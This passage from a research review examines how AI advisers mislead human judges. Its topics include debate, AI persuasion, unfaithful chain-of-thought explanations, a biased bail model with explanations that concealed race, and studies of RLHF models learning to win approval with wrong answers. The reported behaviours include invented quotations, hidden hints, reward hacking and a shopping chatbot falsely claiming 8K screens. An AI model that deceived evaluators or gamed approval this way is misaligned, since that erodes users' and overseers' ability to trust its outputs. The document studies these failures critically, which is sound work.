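Debate outperformed consultancy by 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and by 4.7 points for sceptical judges, though the second figure was not statistically significant. The difference arose mainly because consultants misled the mainstream judges more. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, 39.5% of mainstream judges and 60.9% of sceptical judges kept that answer. People who distrust official accounts may also be slower to accept an AI's argument. However, a test of whether debate helped one group more than the other was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

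Rahman's team also had language models judge the claims while imitating the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These model judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for people. They may be useful for automated checking, but the judgments of a model given a written description of someone's beliefs are not evidence of how far an adviser would move that person.

### How strongly newer systems move people

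The advisers in these experiments were GPT-4 and its immediate successors, and Michael's judges saw through GPT-4's wrong arguments more easily than student debaters' wrong arguments. A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI systems against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

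Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters shifted agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

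These conversations resemble consultancy because one persuader argues for an assigned position with no opponent. But policy questions have no gold label, so a shift in opinion doesn't count as a mistake. The participants also had less reason to be suspicious than a judge who knows the adviser will be wrong half the time. Dishonest consultants as capable as these models would probably mislead judges more often than GPT-4 did, but it is hard to predict how much more often from changes in political opinion.

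The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Limiting an adviser's length may therefore be a simple way to reduce its influence on a judge, although it would also give the judge less evidence.

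Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. An opponent could challenge the false claims, but refuting a claim may take more words than making it, which is a disadvantage when both sides have the same word limit.

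Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A judge who records a verdict right after the conversation therefore does so when the effect is strongest.

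## Decision-makers given explanations that do not match how the answer was reached

Debate judges know that each adviser is defending an assigned answer, but someone who asks an AI system for an answer with reasons will often assume that those reasons led to the answer. An explanation is unfaithful when it leaves out or misstates what produced the answer.

An unfaithful explanation may mislead people even when the answer is right. For example, if a model copies the right answer from a hint in the question but presents a careful derivation, a reader may expect it to do equally well without the hint. A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer and describe how the model went wrong.

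### Cues that models leave out of their explanations

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman introduced a way to detect such mismatches in chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out steps before giving its answer. In such a test, the experimenter asks a question once without a cue and once with a cue that favours one option, such as a remark that an expert would choose B. If the model switches to B, the experimenter checks whether its reasoning mentions the remark. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarizes the 2023 study as finding that cues systematically changed the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations.

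The newer "reasoning models", which are trained to write much longer chains of thought, also leave out cues that influenced their answers. Young cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues, using six types of hint, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced its answer only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some reasoning models even deny having seen a hint that they used.

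Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints that changed their answers ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Someone who reads only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint, even when the model had mentioned it while reasoning.

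These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also disputes that leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful. For example, a hint might prompt a model to look again at option B and find good grounds for it. An explanation that gave those grounds without mentioning the hint would be incomplete, but the grounds would still be real.

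All of these experiments tested models. Nobody gave the explanations to people who had to make a decision, so the results do not show that unfaithful explanations misled anyone. Experiments with people have mostly varied something else, such as whether the answer was correct or how long the explanation was.

### A biased bail model with the bias left out

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) varied how closely an explanation matched how the model worked. Their model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime, two risks that American judges must consider before releasing someone.

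Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted to include. Because the model was a short list of if-then rules, the researchers could also show it to people directly and measure how many would trust it if they knew how it worked.

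They generated three explanations of this model, each a different list of if-then rules. Each explanation matched the model's predictions for at least 97% of defendants. Of the original students, 41 saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
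|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Included | Included | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | Left out | Included | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, and the 9.1% is probably one person out of 11. But the difference between students who saw race and gender in the rules and those who did not is far too large to be chance. The students' reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

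Of the experiments with people in this area, this one most directly supports the claim that unfaithfulness itself creates unwarranted trust, but trust rose only when the explanation hid something the students objected to. The explanation with all four facts was also unfaithful, since it included jail terms and missed court dates, which the model ignored. Yet students who saw it trusted the model no more than those who saw its actual rules. When an explanation that left out race and gender also included the facts students wanted, trust was 88% rather than 70%, but that difference could easily be chance in groups this small.

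An explanation can leave out race and still match the model's predictions because other facts about a defendant carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an extreme case in which two features, *x* and *z*, always have the same value, and the model predicts "risky" whenever *z* is at least 0. An explanation that refers only to *x* matches every prediction, although the model never uses *x*.

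They also give a condition for less extreme cases. A misleading explanation exists whenever

*d* + 2*r* + *a* ≤ *t*

Here *d* is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model, and *r* is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute model that uses only acceptable features. *a* is the extra disagreement from also restricting the substitute's explanation to acceptable features, and *t* is the most disagreement users will tolerate. If *d* is 1%, *r* is 1% and *a* is 0.5%, the sum is 3.5%, so an explanation could mislead users who tolerate 5%. Checking how often an explanation agrees with the model therefore cannot show that the explanation is faithful.

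The students may not have been careless, since they had been told that the explanation came from state-of-the-art machine learning and could not check it. A warning that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes did not give them a way to do so. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection to the experiment on planted diagnostic errors applies here too, because false information will mislead people whatever its source.

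How badly the explanation misled the students also depends on what they objected to. Students who objected to the use of race as an input were clearly misled. But the explanation's rules, which left out race and gender, gave the same prediction as the model for about 98% of defendants, so students who cared only about how the model treated different groups had almost as much reason to worry about those rules as about the model's.

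### Heatmaps that revealed the flaw

In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether revealing a model's flaw keeps people from trusting it too much. They gave 457 hospital clinicians (doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

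Working alone, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. They then saw an AI's predictions, and a randomly chosen half also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI. In three of the six vignettes with AI predictions, the predictions came from a systematically biased model. The table shows the change from unaided accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
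|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that researchers trained to predict age but presented as a pneumonia detector. For one patient without pneumonia, its heatmap highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, all outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. According to the university, the heatmaps did show that the AI was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

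These explanations were therefore faithful in the respect that mattered, yet the biased model reduced accuracy by almost as much with them as without them. Accuracy was 2.3 points higher with the heatmaps (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have made the loss slightly worse or prevented over half of it. The experiment shows that a wrong prediction can substantially reduce accuracy without any explanation, but it doesn't show the effect of unfaithful explanations because it included no unfaithful heatmaps for comparison.

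The law students may have reacted more strongly than the clinicians because a rule that mentions race is easier to recognize as a problem than a coloured patch over a collarbone. The tasks also differed, since students could refuse to deploy a bail model they distrusted, while clinicians who distrusted the AI still had to diagnose the patient.

Other experiments on heatmaps have found small or uncertain benefits. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not significant. In the Milan mammogram experiment, the apparent benefit of heatmaps may have come from familiarity with the images.

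### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Language models produce explanations in prose, which is easier to read than a heatmap. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether such explanations help people check facts. They recruited 80 people through Prolific, in five groups of 16, and asked each person to judge 20 claims as true or false. The claims were unusually hard because they came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool readers.

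For each claim, ChatGPT read ten Wikipedia passages and wrote a short paragraph with a verdict and reasons. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. Other groups saw the passages themselves, or two ChatGPT paragraphs that argued for opposite verdicts.

| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
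| Explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |

Explanations raised participants' agreement with ChatGPT by 26 points when it was right and 14 points when it was wrong. Participants were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad than Jain's fact-checking raters, whose agreement rose by about 15 points in both cases. But they spent about the same time on claims with right and wrong explanations, which suggests they seldom noticed which explanations needed closer checking. Some wrote that an explanation seemed convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

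Si and colleagues call the fall from 49% to 35% significant. With 16 people per group and the spread of scores they report, a standard two-sided test gives a *p* value of about 0.10, so this drop is less certain than it looks. The difference between 35% with the explanation and 56% with the two opposing arguments is more certain.

Participants had almost the same overall accuracy with the passages (73%) as with the explanations (74%). They needed about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation. Seeing both took the longest and did not significantly improve accuracy over the passages alone. A person in a hurry might reasonably choose the explanation for a trivial question, but would risk making more mistakes of the kind that the AI makes.

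Participants who read explanations were less confident than those who read passages, whether they were right or wrong, so confidence did not follow the same pattern as agreement. Their confidence in wrong answers was still fairly high, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People may therefore follow a fluent explanation because they have no better information, without being especially sure of it. Several participants wrote that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

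People who rejected a wrong explanation did so most often because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then gave facts that showed it to be true. Reasons that plainly do not support the verdict can warn the reader of a mistake, which a coherent argument for the same verdict would not have done.

The experiment varied whether the explanations were correct but did not measure whether they reflected how ChatGPT reached its verdicts. It also had no group that saw a verdict without an explanation, so the 35% could be due largely to the verdict rather than the explanation.

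### Reasons written to defend a given verdict

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared AI verdicts given with and without reasons. The 589 American participants, recruited through Prolific, rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI and could revise their answer. About half of the feedback was wrong. One group saw only a label, "true" or "false", and the other saw a label with a reason. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports group sizes of 289 and 300.

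The researchers use "deceptive" to describe feedback that was wrong, whether or not it misreported a model's reasoning. They had GPT-3 complete the phrases "This is true because" and "This is false because" for each headline, so every explanation, honest or deceptive, justified a verdict that the experimenters had already supplied. Differences between honest and deceptive explanations therefore cannot show the effect of unfaithfulness.

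Wrong labels without reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding reasons increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the label alone accounted for about 70% of the total effect in both cases. The regression appears to compare wrong feedback with correct feedback, so the added effect of reasons may include the benefit of good reasons for correct labels as well as the harm of bad reasons for wrong ones.

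Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. They suggest novelty and emotional content as possible causes. A simpler explanation is that people had further to move when the explanation was deceptive. Suppose a participant rates a true headline at 4 and then moves halfway toward the AI's verdict. Correct feedback raises the rating to 4.5, a change of 0.5, and wrong feedback lowers it to 2.5, a change of 1.5, even though the participant gave both the same weight. Anyone who starts out nearer to the truth will show this pattern.

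*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided this problem by choosing people who were uncertain at the start. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, which is evidence against a general advantage for deception. Still, participants who talked to a model that promoted a conspiracy theory rated the model as more informative, and trusted AI more afterward, than those whose model argued against one. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

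In the headline experiment, Danry's team also compared explanations that were logically valid, meaning that the verdict would follow if the explanation were true, with ones that were not. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was invalid. Explanations had added about that much to the effect of the label alone, which suggests that a reason with no logical connection to the verdict persuades people little more than no reason at all. For true headlines, the difference was not significant.

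People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning a first impression, were not significantly less swayed by deceptive explanations. Those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline believed it somewhat more after a deceptive explanation. This may reflect overconfidence, since the researchers did not test what participants actually knew.

The earlier version of the paper also covered trivia, and one of its examples has the wrong gold label. It gives "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and treats an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so a participant who accepted that explanation would have been correct but appeared misled.

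### Longer explanations and overstated certainty

Length might also make an explanation more convincing without making the answer more reliable. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice and short-answer questions in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. This finding applies to fluent text in general, not just to unfaithful explanations, since a long explanation can be faithful.

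The researchers also compared users' confidence in an answer with the model's confidence, measured internally, and called the difference the calibration gap. If the model assigns its answer a 60% probability and the user assigns it 85%, the gap is 25 points. A second measure, the discrimination gap, compares how well users and the model distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Users tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers when they saw the models' default explanations.

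Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. More cautious wording throughout could have reduced overestimation, but it would not have helped users tell right answers from wrong ones, so the smaller discrimination gap suggests that they used the differences in wording. This comparison comes close to a second test of unfaithfulness, because an explanation that sounds certain misrepresents a model with low confidence. But it only tests misstated confidence, and does not show what happens when an explanation conceals the cause of an answer.

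Unfaithful explanations may also tend to be longer. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought that concealed a hint were longer than those that acknowledged it. If readers take length as a sign of care, they might trust the unfaithful ones more. Nobody in these studies tested this with people, and a long chain of thought may not lead to a long explanation for the user.

A more direct experiment could start from wrong answers that a model gave because of a hint. One group would read the model's own explanation, which leaves out the hint. A second would read a version of equal length that includes the hint's role, and a third would see only the answer. If the groups accepted 60%, 40% and 45% of the wrong answers, respectively, leaving out the hint would have raised acceptance by 20 points compared with disclosing it. The model's own explanation would have raised acceptance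 by 15 points compared with the answer alone.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Explanations can also reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, acknowledge that earlier experiments had failed to show this, and argue that the result depends on how hard it is to do the task alone and how hard it is to check the explanation. An explanation should help most when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

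Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a long time by hand, but if an assistant answers 89 and 97, anyone can check the multiplication in under a minute. A page of number theory would also be an explanation, but checking it may take longer than solving the problem. Someone short of time will probably accept the answer unchecked or ignore the assistant.

Vasconcelos and colleagues report evidence that explanations reduced over-reliance without cognitive forcing functions, which other researchers had used to make people engage with the AI's explanation. The effort account also fits much of what Si and colleagues found. A contradiction within a paragraph is easy to notice, and it was the most common reason for rejecting a wrong explanation. Comparing the paragraph with ten Wikipedia passages takes more work. The heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment fit less well, because a highlighted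 collarbone seems easy to notice. Clinicians may have noticed it without knowing what it implied about the prediction.

Making an answer easy to check protects people against wrong answers whether or not the explanation is faithful. In the multiplication example, it makes no difference whether the assistant calculated the factors or remembered them. The students assessing the bail model, however, had to judge the process itself, and checking a few predictions would not have revealed that the model used race.

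To make that process easier to examine, Lakkaraju and Bastani let six law students who had not taken part in the main comparison explore different explanations of the same model. The students used a tool that can show how the model treats defendants of different races or genders. Only one of the six said they would trust the model. That is close to the 9.1% among students who saw the actual rules, although six people are too few for a reliable estimate.

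## Evaluators checking outputs of models trained on human approval

In most of the experiments above, the researchers either planted the assistant's errors or used the errors a finished system made. Training also affects a model's errors. Because RLHF rewards human approval, it could make a model better at producing wrong answers that look right, even if nobody intended this.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check model outputs from before and after training on human approval (RLHF). The evaluators accepted wrong outputs much more often when they came from the trained models. Other researchers later found faults in the training, so it is less clear that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

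### Two tasks and three rewards

Wen's team hired 35 people through the freelance website Upwork for a reading task. They were native English speakers with experience in reading and question-answering work, and most said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each saw a question from QuALITY, two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Unlike the judges in the debate experiments, they could look at the text, but it was usually too long to read carefully in that time.

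The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. The gold label counted a program as correct only if it passed every APPS test for that problem, an average of 34 tests, which was a stricter check than the students could do in ten minutes.

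The researchers started from two small language models. They trained one to imitate the answers and arguments in the debate experiment by Michael and colleagues, and the other to imitate correct programs. Then they trained the models further to earn a reward, using three set-ups:

- In the task-specific reading set-up, the reward model imitated verdicts that human judges had given on arguments in the experiment by Khan and colleagues.
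- In the general reading set-up, the reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and pick the better one.
- In the programming set-up, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they used none in the reward. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers designed the reward to imitate this. The reward correlated with the evaluators' later verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

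In each set-up, evaluators judged outputs that the model produced for 250 questions before and after training. They did not know which version had produced an output, and no evaluator saw the same question twice.

### More approval but no more correct answers

The trained models won more approval in all three set-ups, while the share of their outputs that were correct barely changed.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
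|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, to keep the comparison fair. That left roughly 100 questions in each set-up, so the increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

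The table shows that in programming, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount. Accepting more wrong outputs raises both, while accepting more correct ones raises approval but lowers the error rate, so nearly all of the additional approvals must have gone to wrong programs. The figures suggest that evaluators did not simply become more generous, since they would then have accepted more correct outputs as well.

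In the task-specific reading set-up, the error rate rose much more than approval. If about half of the answers were correct both before and after training, the share of correct answers that evaluators accepted fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 22 points. Their final error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

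These figures show how much more convincing the outputs became, but they do not show over-reliance. No group judged the questions without a model's output, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better without one.

### Effort, confidence and the choice of evaluators

Wen's team found no sign that the evaluators' extra mistakes came from trying less hard with the trained models' outputs. In the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

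The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in the task-specific reading set-up, 76% in the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. The average increase was statistically significant in all three, but only barely in programming (p = 0.049), which had just ten evaluators.

Before the main experiment, Wen and colleagues trained 45 people for the reading task and 20 for programming, then dismissed those who blindly agreed with the model, were careless or cheated. Unscreened evaluators might accept even more wrong answers. But all the evaluators had a time limit, and more time might have reduced the effect. The researchers did not vary the time limit or compare evaluators of different ability.

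Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Ratings above 50% counted as approval, so an evaluator who moved from "unsure" to "probably correct" raised the approval rate. On the reading task, evaluators more often accepted wrong answers with full confidence after the model was trained. On the programming task, they mostly accepted wrong answers with 75% confidence.

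These confidence ratings are hard to interpret because the payment scheme rewarded overconfidence. A programming evaluator earned $9 for a fully confident verdict that was right and $1 for one that was wrong. At 75% confidence, the payments were $4 and $2, and "unsure" always paid $2. An evaluator guessing at random would therefore average $5 by claiming full confidence, $3 at 75% and $2 for "unsure". Wen's team acknowledge that the ratings are not true probabilities.

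### A model trained on correct answers

The researchers also trained models on gold labels, rewarding them only for choosing the correct answer or writing a program that passed every test. People then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. More of the outputs were correct, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the main experiment. Wen and colleagues conclude that the models in that experiment had learned to exploit human weaknesses because their rewards were imperfect.

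The comparison is more informative for programming than for reading. In programming, the gold-label reward applied to the whole output, since every part of a program affects whether it works. In reading, the reward applied only to the chosen answer and did nothing to improve the argument for it. Wen's team report that the arguments were generally unconvincing and led many evaluators to answer "unsure", which counted as disapproval. The low false positive rate in reading may therefore be due only to the model arguing badly for right and wrong answers alike.

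### How wrong outputs became more convincing

Evaluators explained their verdicts in writing, which let the researchers look for what had misled them. On the reading task, the model invented evidence or quoted the text selectively both before and after training. The evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical before training, but fitted the answer better afterwards. For example, in one science-fiction story, the correct answer was that the Belphins are robots, but both versions of the model answered that they are an alien race and supported this with quotations. An evaluator rejected the untrained model's quotation as not supporting the answer, but accepted the trained model's as the evidence needed.

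The untrained model also contradicted itself, in one case defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. The trained model kept to one answer, and its reasoning errors were subtler. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, contradictions were also the most common reason people rejected ChatGPT's wrong explanations, so training a model to avoid them takes away one of the best signs readers have that an answer is wrong.

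Any training that made the model write more coherently might have had some of this effect. The starting model was small and had seen only 531 examples of answers with arguments, so part of its low false positive rate reflects poor writing. The experiment did not include a comparison with a model that learned to write better without a reward for approval.

On the programming task, evaluators often began by looking for common mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, which made them harder to follow, so evaluators relied on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the tests in the collection, while the untrained model's passed 58.3%. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the untrained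 model's failed the first one.

The model unsurprisingly learned to pass easy tests, since its reward depended on two of them. But the evaluators' tests were new to the model, so the skill carried over to real people. Readability was not part of the reward, so its decline must be a side effect of the training.

Wen's team also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a signal. On the model Wen's team studied, the probe did little better than guessing. Wen and colleagues infer that unintended misleading behaviour may differ from behaviour that researchers train deliberately. It is also possible that nothing in the model's internal activity marked its wrong programs as wrong, so the probe had nothing to detect.

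### Stories missing from the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the experiment after trying to build on its code. They first repeated the training with the general reading reward and, like Wen's team, saw the reward rise while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting model that Wen's team had released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

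So they inspected the code and found two serious problems. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It therefore could not check the argument and could reward only what sounded plausible.

The model in training did not receive the whole story either. The code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), from an average of about 5,000. Chandna's team had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question.

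A model that answered correctly whenever it had enough information, and guessed otherwise, would be right about 57% of the time. Wen and colleagues reported that training raised approval but not correctness, which had hardly any room to rise. A model in this position can increase its reward mainly by arguing better for its guesses. Inventing quotations is an obvious way to do this when it has not seen the relevant part of the story.

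The missing text could also explain why evaluators accepted fewer correct answers after the model was trained with the task-specific reward. Each question's wrong option was the one that had tempted the most readers. If a model argues from general plausibility, without the story, the tempting answer may well be easier to defend than the correct one.

Wen's team had taken the success of their gold-label training as a sign that they had implemented RLHF correctly. But that training used gold labels in place of the reward model, so it could not have revealed that the reward model was missing the story. Its success does suggest that the model being trained could learn something about correct answers from the little text it was given or from the wording of the questions.

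The programming set-up also cut text short, though less severely. It truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this may have encouraged dense programs, which would be harder for people to read. They did not test this idea, and would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the programming result.

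### The training with the faults removed

Chandna's team then repeated the general reading set-up, giving both the reward model and the model in training the full story. They used Llama 3.1 because Llama 2, which Wen's team had used, could not process texts that long. They also had the model reason before answering instead of answering first, and rewrote the reward model's instructions.

Accuracy rose from 49%, about what guessing would give, to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The new run showed no reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define as the reward going up while true accuracy goes down. (An appendix gives 36% and 70% for accuracy over the course of training. The model at first often ran out of space before it gave an answer.)

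The newer model or the new instructions could have caused the improvement, so the re-analysis included another run that kept both but left out the restored text. Accuracy in that run stayed close to chance. Access to the full story therefore made a very large difference to what the model learned, which is the re-analysis's strongest result.

The same run weakens Chandna and colleagues' claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, because accuracy did not fall when they removed the text again. The older model or the original instructions must have contributed too. The researchers take this as a sign that the original result was fragile.

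They also count reward hacking only when accuracy falls. But accuracy fell by only about two points in the original experiment, and Wen's team based their argument on approval rising without a matching rise in correctness. If the reward rose in the run with missing text while accuracy stayed near chance, the model was earning it by some means other than being right, which would still be the problem Wen's team described.

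The re-analysis covers one of the three set-ups. Chandna's team expect the task-specific reading reward to have the same faults, since its model never saw the story either, but they did not retrain it. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, which limited how many they could do. Most importantly, they did not show any outputs to people.

### The original team's reply

The re-analysis first appeared in a December 2025 forum post, which included a reply from the original team. The team said they had deliberately hidden the story from the reward model to imitate human raters who lack the time to check a long article. They compared this to the debate experiments, in which judges could not read the story either.

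But Khan's judges had software that verified quotations, among other help that the reward model lacked. For them, a verified quotation was good evidence. The task-specific reward model learned from their verdicts, so it could have learned to value quotations and then rewarded invented ones, because nothing in Wen's training checked them.

On the shortened texts, Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often cuts text to save computing power, and that smaller companies may have the same problem even if the largest do not. This is a fair point about how developers work, but it supports a narrower claim than the paper's, which presented the training as standard practice. The paper's discussion did not mention that the model usually lacked the information to answer. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the inputs of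 the model in training, which did see the beginning, so the list is not a reliable record of what each model saw.

The two teams also disagreed about the word "unintended". Wen's team had contrasted their work with experiments in which researchers deliberately induced misleading behaviour. Chandna's team argued that hiding the story from the reward model made the work closer to those experiments. Wen's team answered that they had never instructed the model to deceive or rewarded deception itself, and that flawed rewards alone do not make the outcome intended. They acknowledged that intention is a matter of degree.

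The reading experiment resembles real use, where people often ask a model questions it lacks the information to answer. If raters cannot check the answers and prefer confident ones, training will reward confident guesses. The experiment is reasonable evidence about that situation, but much weaker evidence about training in which the model could find the right answer.

### What people accepted and what RLHF produces

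Wen and colleagues' results support the claim that people accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models than from the untrained ones. The re-analysis did not retest this claim and gives little reason to doubt it, because the faults affected the models' training rather than the human evaluation. The evaluators had the complete story and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

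The evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs is much weaker. The reading result came from training in which neither the model nor the reward model had the information it needed, and accuracy rose sharply when Chandna and colleagues supplied that information. The programming result is less vulnerable to this criticism, but its reward came from an automatic rule that imitated hurried testers, so it shows what might happen if raters ran only a couple of easy tests.

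Higher accuracy would not, however, rule out more convincing errors. Suppose training raises accuracy from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected run, and also raises the false positive rate from 47% to 70%, as in Wen's experiment. Evaluators would then accept wrong answers in about 20% of all cases, down from 24%, because the model makes fewer mistakes. But they would be more likely to accept any given wrong answer. Testing whether this happens would require showing people wrong answers from before and after the corrected training.

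### Training a chatbot that has the facts

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see a full table of each product's features, so it had all the facts it needed to be truthful. The shopper could not see the table and had to rely on the chatbot. Another language model played the shoppers, choosing a product and selecting the preferred conversation from each pair.

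The researchers scored each purchase by how well it met the shopper's needs. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. If the shopper bought a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if the cheapest suitable television cost $800, a shopper who paid $1,000 for another suitable one would score 0.8.

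When shoppers gave their ratings right after the conversation, training steadily raised satisfaction while the value of their purchases fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, a shopper wanted an 8K screen, and the trained chatbot claimed that two of the three products had one when none did.

The chatbot had the correct information throughout, so the raters' lack of information was enough to produce false claims. This answers part of the objection to Wen's reading experiment. But the raters were simulated, and Liang's team designed the task so that the raters could not check the chatbot's claims before rating it.

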